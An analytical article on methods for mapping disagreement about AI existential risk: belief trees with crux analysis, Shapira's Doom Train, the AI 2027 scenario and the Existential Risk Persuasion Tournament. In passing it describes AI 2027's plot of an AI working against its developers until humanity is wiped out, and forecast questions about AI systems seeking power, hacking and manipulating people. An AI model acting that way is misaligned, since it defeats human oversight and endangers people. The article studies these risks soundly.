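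The tool shows two numbers at most nodes, and they are easy to misread. At the node for a single dominant AI, the main number would be 5.1%, the chance that one AI dominates and the future ends in catastrophe. The number below it would be 5.1% / 60% = 8.5%, the same chance assuming that AI makes the danger greater. The chance of catastrophe if one AI dominates is a third number, 5.1% / 30% = 17%.

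### Sensitivity and crux analysis

Two more imaginary people, Ivy and Jack, both assume that AI makes the danger greater, so they need only the second split.

| | Ivy | Jack |
|---|---|---|
| One AI dominates (*p*) | 60% | 30% |
| Catastrophe if one dominates (*s*) | 50% | 20% |
| Catastrophe if there are several (*m*) | 5% | 10% |
| Total = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*m* | 32% | 13% |

The tool's *sensitivity analysis* calculates how quickly the total changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed. This is the derivative of the total with respect to that input: *p* for the danger from one AI, 1 − *p* for the danger from several, and *s* − *m* for the chance that one dominates. If Ivy raises her estimate of the danger from one AI by one percentage point, her total rises by 0.6 points. Jack's total is most sensitive to the danger from several AIs, and rises by 0.7 points for each point he adds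 to that estimate.

Jack might therefore want to think harder about several systems. But he and Ivy differ by only five points on that input, so it is a poor place to look for the source of their disagreement. The *crux analysis* accounts for the size of the difference by replacing one of a person's inputs with the other person's and recalculating the total. Ivy and Jack start 19 points apart.

| Input they agree on | If Ivy adopts Jack's value | If Jack adopts Ivy's value |
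|---|---|---|
| One AI dominates | Ivy 18.5%, gap 5.5 | Jack 16%, gap 16 |
| Catastrophe if one dominates | Ivy 14%, gap 1 | Jack 22%, gap 10 |
| Catastrophe if there are several | Ivy 34%, gap 21 | Jack 9.5%, gap 22.5 |

In the last row, agreeing moves the totals further apart. Ivy is more worried than Jack overall but less worried about several systems, so accepting Jack's figure there makes Ivy even more worried overall. If they judged their progress by their headline probabilities, they would think this part of the conversation had gone badly, even though they had just settled one of their disagreements.

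The tool draws two bars for every node because the change in the total depends on which person adopts the other's value. Ivy and Jack differ by 30 points on the danger if one AI dominates. Ivy thinks there is a 60% chance of that happening, so adopting Jack's value moves Ivy's total by 60% × 30 = 18 points. Jack thinks the chance is 30%, so adopting Ivy's value moves Jack's total by 9 points.

The bars don't show what share of the gap each node explains. Adopting Jack's three values one at a time would lower Ivy's total by 18 points, lower it by 13.5 and raise it by 2, which adds up to a net fall of 29.5. Adopting all three together lowers it by only 19, because once Ivy accepts that a single dominant AI is less dangerous, it matters less whether one AI dominates.

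Users can also enter ranges. If Ivy gave 40–80% for one AI dominating, 30–70% for the danger from it and 0–10% for the danger from several, the worst-case setting would give a total between 12% and 58%. The team recommends a different setting, which draws each input separately, so high and low values partly cancel and the range is narrower. Like the health economist's method in the last section, this treats a person's errors about different inputs as unrelated.

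The site includes ready-made worldviews of well-known people, such as Yann LeCun, for users to compare with their own. A language model generated these from public statements and the people haven't endorsed them, so a crux that a user finds this way may not reflect a real disagreement with that person.

### One structure for everybody

Herrington's team wanted a tree that people could use whatever they believed about AI, a property they call worldview independence. They decided that every part had to be a mathematical statement, since people generally agree on few other things. For example, dividing the future into "one AI" and "several" doesn't commit anyone to a view on which is likelier or worse.

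Users soon objected that some of the divisions were not meaningful to them. One commenter found the question about an internal model basically irrelevant to the danger from superintelligence. The team replied that "AI" also covers old systems like the chess computer Deep Blue, and that the danger from a system that does not understand what it is doing seems different in kind from the danger from one that does. Another commenter would have separated specialised AI from misaligned superintelligence from the start.

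Others found that the structure left out the questions they cared about most, such as how fast AI will improve, whether today's alignment techniques will keep working, and whether governments will take the risk seriously, perhaps by agreeing to a ban. The team accepted that some parts of a shared structure will be meaningless to some people and essential to others.

These omissions can make the crux analysis misleading. Suppose Kai and Lena agree that the risk is 5% with a strict international treaty and 40% without one, however many AI systems there are. Kai gives the treaty a 20% chance and Lena gives it 80%, so their totals are 33% and 12%. The tree has no node for treaties, so Kai has to enter 33% both for one AI and for several, and Lena has to enter 12% for both. If they think the two cases are equally likely, the crux analysis will show two disagreements, one about how dangerous one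 AI is and one about how dangerous several are, each worth half the gap, even though Kai and Lena disagree only about how likely the treaty is.

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, by Molly Hickman and Rajashree Agrawal, develops Hickman's suggestion that people forecast on each other's trees. This suits cases like this one, where a shared tree doesn't match how people think. If Lena drew a tree that began with the treaty and Kai filled it in, they would immediately see 80% next to 20%. They could also ask whether they disagree about how likely something is, how much it matters, or whether two things are correlated. However, this is slow. If ten people each filled in everyone else's tree, they would have to complete ninety, and there would still be no common set of nodes on which to compare all ten people.

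Even the project's members didn't all settle on one structure. An early shared draft had about a dozen nodes on what AI systems can do and only two on the world around them. One member thought many of the nodes hid disagreements about definitions, such as whether an AI that is merely indifferent to people counts as misaligned. This member built a separate tool that multiplies three probabilities: that the conditions people depend on can change for the worse, that AI is powerful enough to change them, and that the damage outpaces people's ability to repair it. The rest of the team also had trouble with definitions and debated what it means for AI to make a catastrophe "more likely", which was the first split in their tree.

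### MTAIR's map of hypotheses

An older project has a much more complicated structure. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), by seven people, including David Manheim, maps the main hypotheses in the debate and the links between them. It builds on an earlier diagram of cruxes by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, a literature review, and conversations with experts.

A map of this kind can show one hypothesis affecting several others, so Kai and Lena's treaty could have a node with arrows to every danger it would reduce. This makes the map harder to fill in, because a claim that depends on three yes-or-no questions needs a probability for each of the eight possible combinations of answers, and one that depends on five needs 32. Such a map therefore suits a research team better than two friends with half an hour. The group planned to draw the map first and then collect numbers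 from experts, and by the time of the report it had software that could take probability estimates.

### The Doom Train

Liron Shapira's checklist requires much less. His "Doom Train" has eleven stops, each a claim that might let someone reject the case for doom. A person who accepts none of them stays on the train to the end and should have a high P(doom). Shapira says the arguments form more of a lattice than a line. With newcomers, he usually just asks where they want to get off.

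Liam Robins, a mathematics student, put a probability on each stop after debating Shapira at a conference. He gave his result in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025). Fourteen months later, he went through the stops again in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026).

| Claim | June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming soon | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
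| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| People will stop a misaligned AI in time (two stops merged) | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50%, soon cut to 25% | 25% |
| Superintelligence can be aligned | 20% | 20% |
| Once it is aligned, there will be peace | 80% | 80% |
| Unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% |
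| Believing in AI doom is bad reasoning | no number | no number |

In the 2026 version, most of the risk comes from a chain in which one escape after another fails:

95% × 99% × 99% × 85% × 75% × 80% × 70% × 99% = 32.9%

The "peace" claim applies outside this chain, to the 46.6% of futures in which AI turns out harmless, moral or under control. Robins gives those futures a 20% chance of going wrong anyway, which adds 46.6% × 20% = 9.3%, for a total of 42.2%.

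The total from the claims alone had been 37.5% in late June 2025. Progress in AI agents and mathematics made Robins more confident that AGI was coming, which by itself would have raised the total to 42%. Robins also became more doubtful that intelligence brings goodness, partly because AI systems had done things they admitted were wrong. This change by itself would also have raised the total to 42%. But companies and officials had responded to a series of AI accidents, so Robins now thought people were more likely to stop a dangerous system in time, which by itself would have lowered the total to 34%.

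So the probabilities of the claims changed by less than five points altogether. The headline figure rose fivefold because Robins changed the adjustments applied after the claims. In 2025 there were three adjustments: 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters expected humanity to be fine, and 0.6 because AI developers and top officials seemed unworried.

| Date | From the claims | Adjustment | Headline |
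|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 30.6% | × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 2.8% |
| Late June 2025 | 37.5% | × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 | 3.4% |
| During a second debate, July 2025 | 37.5% | × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 8% |
| August 2026 | 42.2% | 40% weight on this, 60% on the superforecasters' 0.88% | 17.4% |

With the old adjustments, the new claims would have given only 3.8%. A commenter had noticed in 2025 that the three adjustment factors multiply to 0.09, so even someone whose claims made doom certain would have reported 9%. Robins also called them Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, not the probability. Applied to the odds, 0.09 would have turned 37.5% into about 5%, not 3.4%.

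Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* records the July conversation in which Robins's estimate rose from 3% to 8%. Part of the increase came from Shapira's argument that humanity's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because people would have seen only survival whether or not extinction was near. Part came from hearing Shapira read out warnings from former national security officials whom Robins had assumed to be unconcerned. Both are good reasons to raise an estimate, but it is less clear that the increase lasted. Robins said at the end that the gut feeling was still about 5%, and the 2026 article uses 3.38% as the starting point for its increase without mentioning the 8%.

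Robins published enough detail for readers to see all this, including that the 60% weight on superforecasters was "largely arbitrary". A reader who saw only the two headline figures might have thought that a year of AI news had made doom five times as likely.

Shapira warns against taking the arithmetic too seriously, since the stops overlap and an accurate model might need 11,000 of them. His guests almost never change their number. He describes one guest's five-point increase as his greatest victory, and otherwise values the train for cataloguing positions. A fellow podcaster reported "train fatigue" and advised him to discuss only a guest's one or two most important stops.

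### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, makes its case as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of Carlsmith's reviewers, wrote it with three others. The story follows an imaginary company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research, until its staff find signs that the newest one is working against them. It then splits into two endings. In one, the company races on, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems it can understand, and people survive, though a small group holds enormous power.

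Unlike a percentage at a node, a story can show how one event leads to the next. Someone who doubts *AI 2027* can name the month when it stops being believable and say what they think the company or the government would have done instead. But readers learn about one path in great detail and hardly anything about the thousands of others, and the fork has no probabilities on it. Adding detail also makes a story less likely to be true, but tends to make it feel more likely. The title also caused a misunderstanding. The writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, so they could expect events to happen later than in the story without being wrong about the rest.

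### Extracting arguments automatically

Most people who argue about AI will never fill in a tree, but many have explained their views at length in print or on podcasts. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) uses language models to turn written arguments into networks like those MTAIR drew by hand. The models first identify which claims support others, then add probabilities. Meyer applied the method to Carlsmith's report and says it does weeks of work in minutes, although the checks on its accuracy are still preliminary.

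After extracting the arguments, Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk in the podcast interviews with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. They used language models to find the premises on which each of the 9,182 pairs clashed. They then looked for *root* disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. The table compares these with how often each kind of premise appeared in the arguments.

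| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 29% | 40% |
| What will happen | 11% | 26% |
| What is true now | 39% | 19% |
| What is good or bad | 17% | 11% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure with the help of other AI systems. Their P(doom) figures don't show on which points they agree or disagree.

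Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments against the source material. They found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196 of them. This is evidence that the extraction is accurate, but the check didn't cover the later step, in which language models decide where two arguments conflict. The method also doesn't allow follow-up questions, whereas two speakers who met might find that some of their differences were only verbal.

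### Evidence from users

Most of the evidence that such tools help people understand each other better is anecdotal. Herrington's team say that building their tree made them take more seriously the danger of a powerful, well-meaning AI making a mistake. That benefit came from designing the tree, and people who only move the sliders may not get it. Robins changed his mind in conversation with a persistent host, so the change can't be credited to the checklist alone. Koçak and colleagues report no experiment testing whether their maps help readers follow the debate.

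Hickman and Agrawal ran a small trial at a forecasting conference in 2023. Half the participants wrote questions that might bear on a hard forecast, such as what share of married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half used the questions to make forecasts and judged how informative they were. On average, the judges rated questions from a specially trained language model above those written by people. Forecasting researchers have since developed this way of testing questions much further. The trial did not measure whether the participants came to understand one another.

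It would be easy to measure whether the tree helps Ivy understand Jack's estimate. She could guess his three inputs before and after they used the tree together, while another pair made the same kind of guesses before and after talking for the same amount of time without it. If the tree helps, Ivy's guesses should improve more than the other pair's, whether or not anyone's P(doom) changes.

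## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of human extinction, explained their estimates in writing, and tried to change one another's minds. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research identified the superforecasters, helps lead the institute. Participants gave estimates before and after hearing the other side, so comparing those estimates can show whether open argument changes people's overall probabilities.

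The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. A summary by the institute and Rose Hadshar lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but it also reports answers from 88 superforecasters, so there can't have been only 80.

### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the design in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to engage with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their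 forecasts during the tournament.

Every participant estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war and other sources by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered some of 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000. Neither definition covers a permanent AI takeover that nearly everyone survives.

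In their call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for explanations that would persuade others to change their views in the right direction. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. These votes could reward persuasion, but nobody could yet tell whether it had moved people's views in the right direction.

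### Reciprocal scoring

For the short-range questions, the institute set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It used a *proper scoring rule*, under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. One such rule penalises the square of the error. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance and reports 20% expects a penalty of

20% × (1 − 0.2)² + 80% × 0.2² = 0.16

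Reporting zero would raise the expected penalty to 0.20, and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25.

Paying forecasters a small bonus for accuracy doesn't work for a question about 2100, because hardly anyone will make an effort today for a small bonus in 78 years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that slow feedback makes ordinary forecasting tournaments poorly suited to existential risk.

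*Reciprocal scoring* scores predictions against other people's forecasts instead of the unknown answer. Participants gave their own estimate, which did not count toward their score, and then predicted the estimates of the superforecasters and of the experts. The closer their predictions were, the higher their score. If the target group is careful and well informed, thinking hard about the question is a good way to predict the group's answer.

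Karger and collaborators tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions with checkable answers. They offered one third of the participants a reward for accuracy, another third a reward for predicting what superforecasters would say, and the rest no reward. The two groups offered rewards were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the group offered none.

Reciprocal scoring has a weakness when a forecaster thinks the target group is wrong. Suppose an AI expert puts the risk of extinction at 10% but expects superforecasters to say 0.4%. She will score best by predicting 0.4%, and the reward gives her no reason to check whether her own 10% is right. The method can also reward people for knowing their colleagues. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small community and often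 discuss their forecasts.

People with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. If the scores measure good judgment about the distant future, this is a reason to worry less. But the evidence is limited, especially for the experts. The top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score, a group of five people, had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole.

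### What the two groups predicted

The table shows the final medians for AI, as Hadshar reports them.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but their estimate for 2100 is only eight times as high, so the groups disagree partly about how soon the danger will come.

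Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives 0.38 / 2.13 = 18% for superforecasters and 3 / 12 = 25% for AI experts. Medians don't divide exactly, but these figures suggest that the groups roughly agree about how often an AI catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone, and disagree much more about whether there will be a catastrophe.

For asteroids and other dangers outside human control, which have a long record to learn from, both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 0.004%, so the experts weren't more pessimistic about everything. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. Karger thinks this may reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is, although someone could also think that AI makes the other dangers worse.

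As with Carlsmith's premises, expectations of slow technical progress explain little of the gap. The median date for an advanced AI system, which the institute defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046 among AI experts and 2060 among superforecasters. The groups disagreed more about the economic effects of such systems. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2–3%.

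The participants' written arguments fit this pattern. Those who gave low estimates argued that people would keep AI away from critical systems, regulate it and defend themselves, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. Those who gave high estimates replied that people would find the efficiency gains from handing control to AI too large to turn down, and that a hostile system might need to succeed only once. Many of these points are about human institutions, and knowledge of AI does not settle them.

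After the tournament, participants also answered questions that assumed AGI by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, and the AI experts' was 6%. The same people had earlier given 0.225% and 2% for extinction caused by AI, and Hadshar concludes that assuming AGI more than quadruples the superforecasters' estimate. Some of that increase may come from the wording, because the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about human extinction without naming AI as the cause. Without any assumption about AGI, superforecasters and experts also gave medians of 1% and 6% for extinction from any cause.

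Despite their different estimates, both groups would have divided extra money and research time among the risks in much the same way. When the institute asked how they would allocate another $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both gave AI the largest share. A policymaker who saw only the estimates of 0.38% and 3% might have expected them to disagree.

### What four months of discussion changed

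| Median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Before discussion | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Difference | 5.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Ratio | 12 | 8 |

The difference between the two sides halved, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither side materially moved the other. The superforecasters' median fell, moving further from the experts' original view. Only the experts moved towards the other side, and Karger says news about AI safety at the time may have caused this. The change passed a standard test of statistical significance, but the test assumes independent forecasts, and the participants had been reading one another's arguments for months.

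Dropout could also have affected the comparison. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If five experts say 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, their median is 6%. If the two most worried leave, the median falls to 3% without anyone changing their mind. Karger calls the dropout a big problem for measuring changes of opinion, and says it could equally have hidden some persuasion. But Karger suspects that those who left would not have moved much, and still considers the final medians representative of the people who signed up.

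Karger and colleagues find the lack of movement puzzling if participants weighed evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to be proved embarrassingly wrong in their lifetime. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

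The overestimates are mistakes, but the pattern of forecasts has a more innocent explanation. Someone who expects AI to improve exponentially will predict modest changes at first and enormous ones later, so their early forecasts may be almost the same as those of a sceptic who expects slow, steady progress. Karger makes a similar point about why short-range questions do little to separate the two groups.

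Some exchanges turned up facts that one person had overlooked, and led to revised forecasts. In others, an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence, so neither gave the other a reason to change their forecast. Karger followed the discussions as they happened and compares the worst of them to "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

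### Criticisms of the tournament

Former participants described some of the reasons in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which point they had forgotten the details. They had a dozen teammates, mostly identified only by anonymous usernames, and many of the teammates' notes seemed hasty. Another participant had wanted to set up calls and could not remember ever changing their mind in a written comment thread. A third wondered whether putting experts and superforecasters on separate teams had encouraged "tribal stubbornness".

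Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because the institute found that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. Karger replies that critics can say of any study that people should have tried harder, and that participants in this one put in more effort than those in earlier studies of the same risks. He would now ask fewer questions, though, and give the debates more structure. The institute tried to do both in a follow-up in which people who disagreed strongly about AI searched for cruxes.

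Another weakness is that the experts were volunteers. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, and such refusals may have narrowed the gap between the groups. The gap between all superforecasters and all AI researchers could therefore be larger or smaller than the one in the tournament.

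The Unjournal, which commissions and publishes evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the tournament report in 2024: *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and *Evaluation 2 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It later used the language model Claude 4.5 to compare the report with the version in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. According to the comparison, the evaluators' comments might explain some of the changes, but the published version left out several major suggestions, including more statistical inference. The Unjournal invited corrections to this assessment.

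More statistical inference would be useful because the expert groups are small. With 29 answers, a standard 95% interval for the median runs from about the ninth-lowest answer to the ninth-highest. That interval can be wide because opinions about AI are so spread out, and it accounts only for chance, not for how the experts were recruited.

Both groups' estimates may also be sensitive to how the question is presented. In a separate survey, members of the public first gave a median probability of 2% for extinction caused by AI, then one in 30 million after seeing the odds of several known rare events. At the time of the interview, Karger had not yet tried this with superforecasters or experts.

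### How accurate were the short-range forecasts?

By mid-2025, 38 questions had known answers, and the institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters typically failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

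Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the groups had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
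| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so anyone who underestimated that improvement was likely to miss all four. The evidence for the experts' view of AI progress is therefore much weaker than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that multiplying the four ratios would give if the results were unrelated.

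Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and the experts were further off. Because the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, their better results on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of the field.

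None of this shows which group is right about 2100. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The AI results do weaken the case for trusting superforecasters about the speed of AI progress, but correcting their forecasts of that speed needn't change their estimates of extinction risk very much. A superforecaster who holds both of the group's median views sees an even chance of advanced AI by 2060 and a 0.38% risk of extinction from AI by 2100. If they become certain that advanced AI will arrive by 2060 and change nothing else, their estimate of the risk can at most double, to 0.76%, which is about a quarter of the experts' 3%.

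To close the rest of the gap, the superforecasters would have to change their minds about how dangerous advanced AI is or how well people will handle it. Faster progress might be a reason to do so, since it leaves less time to prepare. But a gold medal in mathematics shows only that AI systems are more capable than the superforecasters expected, not whether such systems will pursue harmful goals or whether governments will stop them.

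More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute also planned a panel of experts, now called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to forecast AI progress repeatedly. Repeated forecasts can show whether disagreements narrow as evidence arrives, which a four-month tournament about the year 2100 was too short to test.

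## Conditional trees of forecasting questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the institute that ran the tournament asked people which events in the coming decades would change their forecast of extinction, and calculated how much they could expect to learn from each one.

### From interviews to questions

A *conditional tree* starts with a person's current forecast and branches according to whether some event happens. Each branch ends in a revised forecast or leads to another event. An event belongs in the tree if knowing whether it happened would help the person estimate the risk, even if the event causes nothing. The events therefore don't have to be steps on the way to catastrophe, as they are in Carlsmith's chain.

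The team interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, for about an hour each. Interviewees first gave their probability that AI would cause extinction before 2100, using the tournament's definition of extinction. They then named an event that would greatly raise this probability and that they thought had at least a 10% chance of happening by a date such as 2030. They usually repeated the exercise for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070. The team offered $1,000 for the best questions. Many experts said the format made them think in new ways, though they tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events rather than more likely but duller ones.

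The team then turned these ideas into 75 questions with checkable answers. For example, one expert imagined AI locking large numbers of people out of an important part of life, as a blacklist might. The resulting question lists five ways this could happen by 2030, any one of which would make the answer yes. In one, AI systems stop at least 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. In another, they restrict internet access for more than 10% of a country's population for three months.

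Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The team used their answers, and the guesses of colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose eleven questions. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of these. A follow-up survey added two more questions. The superforecasters also rated ten popular questions about AI from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts had less time, and each answered a random selection of three or six questions. On average, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% and the experts at 17%.

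### Value of information

Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 1% and thinks that a certain event has a 10% chance of happening. If it happens, they will raise their forecast to 5.5%. If it doesn't, they will lower it to 0.5%. These two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, have to average back to the original one:

10% × 5.5% + 90% × 0.5% = 0.55% + 0.45% = 1%

If the average were higher than the person's current forecast, they would already have a reason to raise it. The superforecasters often made mistakes in this calculation at first. Someone whose forecast is 1% contradicts themselves if they say that a 10%-likely event would raise it to 20%, because that branch alone would contribute 2% to the average. People who made this mistake were asked to revise their answers.

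The *value of information* of a question is how much a person expects its answer to move their main forecast. Write U for extinction and c for the event:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U given not c), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a forecast that moves from p to q, it is

D(q, p) = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

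which gives an answer in bits. For the person at 1%:

- If the event happens, D(5.5%, 1%) = 0.0718 bits.
- If it doesn't, D(0.5%, 1%) = 0.0022 bits.
- The value of information is 10% × 0.0718 + 90% × 0.0022 = 0.0092 bits.

A figure in bits means little by itself, and it puts people with very low forecasts at a disadvantage, because they are nearly certain already and have less to learn. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide it by the value of the most informative answer possible, which is finding out whether extinction will happen. That value is the entropy of the forecast:

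−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At 1% this is 0.0808 bits, so the question scores 0.0092 / 0.0808 = 11.4% of the maximum.

A question scores highly only if its event is reasonably likely as well as alarming. If the same person thought another event would raise their estimate of the risk to 50%, but gave it only a one-in-1,000 chance, that question would score 2.9%.

### The highest-scoring questions

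Interview questions that would be answered by about 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions over the same period (p = .025). For later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten popular ones.

The table gives the average score, as a percentage of the maximum, for the questions that mattered most to either group. All but the last question came from the interviews. Even the best question scored only 6.34% with the superforecasters, so on average they expected its answer to remove about a sixteenth of their uncertainty.

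| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world responds badly | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI locks many people out of voting, banking, travel or similar | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an AI system that sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
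| Experts think small groups could make an extinction-level pathogen | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is huge, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI matches graduate students in an exam (popular question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The top question has three conditions. AI systems must cause more than a million deaths within a year, a panel must find that nobody in charge of them intended this, and two years later a panel must judge that the world's response has reduced the chance of a similar disaster by less than 10%. The question about power-seeking is whether developers will try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $5 million after it does something like hacking, manipulating people or taking control of a bank account.

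Superforecasters learned most from questions about visible harm. Experts cared about harm too, but also gave high scores to questions about alignment, which 15 of the 21 interviewed experts had themselves raised. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a similar split in the institute's study, in which sceptics and worried experts worked together.

Some news would move the two groups' forecasts in opposite directions. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts would multiply their forecasts by 1.5 on average, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters took the absence of an aligned AGI as a sign that nobody had built any AGI. The experts may have pictured a world full of misaligned AGIs. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that a list of events can hide such differences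 between people's views of the world.

The experts, who were the people most worried about AI, also didn't expect the news by 2030 to change their minds much. Their average score was 0.63% for questions due by 2030 and 5.9% for later ones, a difference that was statistically significant despite the small sample. This suggests that the next few years may not settle the argument.

### The tree as a whole

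Scores for single questions don't measure the combined effect of several events. Seven of the superforecasters therefore considered all 16 combinations of outcomes for four top questions: the lockout, the million deaths, the pathogen and the power-seeking system. Their average forecast would rise to 10.7 times its starting value if all four events happened, and fall to about 0.3 times that value if none did.

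Their average forecast for extinction was also higher than in the main survey, at 0.94% compared with 0.25%. Most of the rise came from two people, who had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. The other five hadn't changed their forecasts. These two people may have reacted to news about AI during the more than half a year between the surveys, or they may have noticed something while working through the combinations. In the second case, the tree would have changed their minds, but the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

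### How much the comparison proves

The lockout question's high score comes largely from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their AI risk forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer scores 25% of the maximum, while the other seven people's answers scored about 0.5% on average. Without it, the interview questions due by 2030 would be roughly six times, rather than nine times, as informative as the popular ones. Two months earlier, the same person's one-minute answers had given the question a score of only 1.8%. The score for the million deaths also depends mainly on one person.

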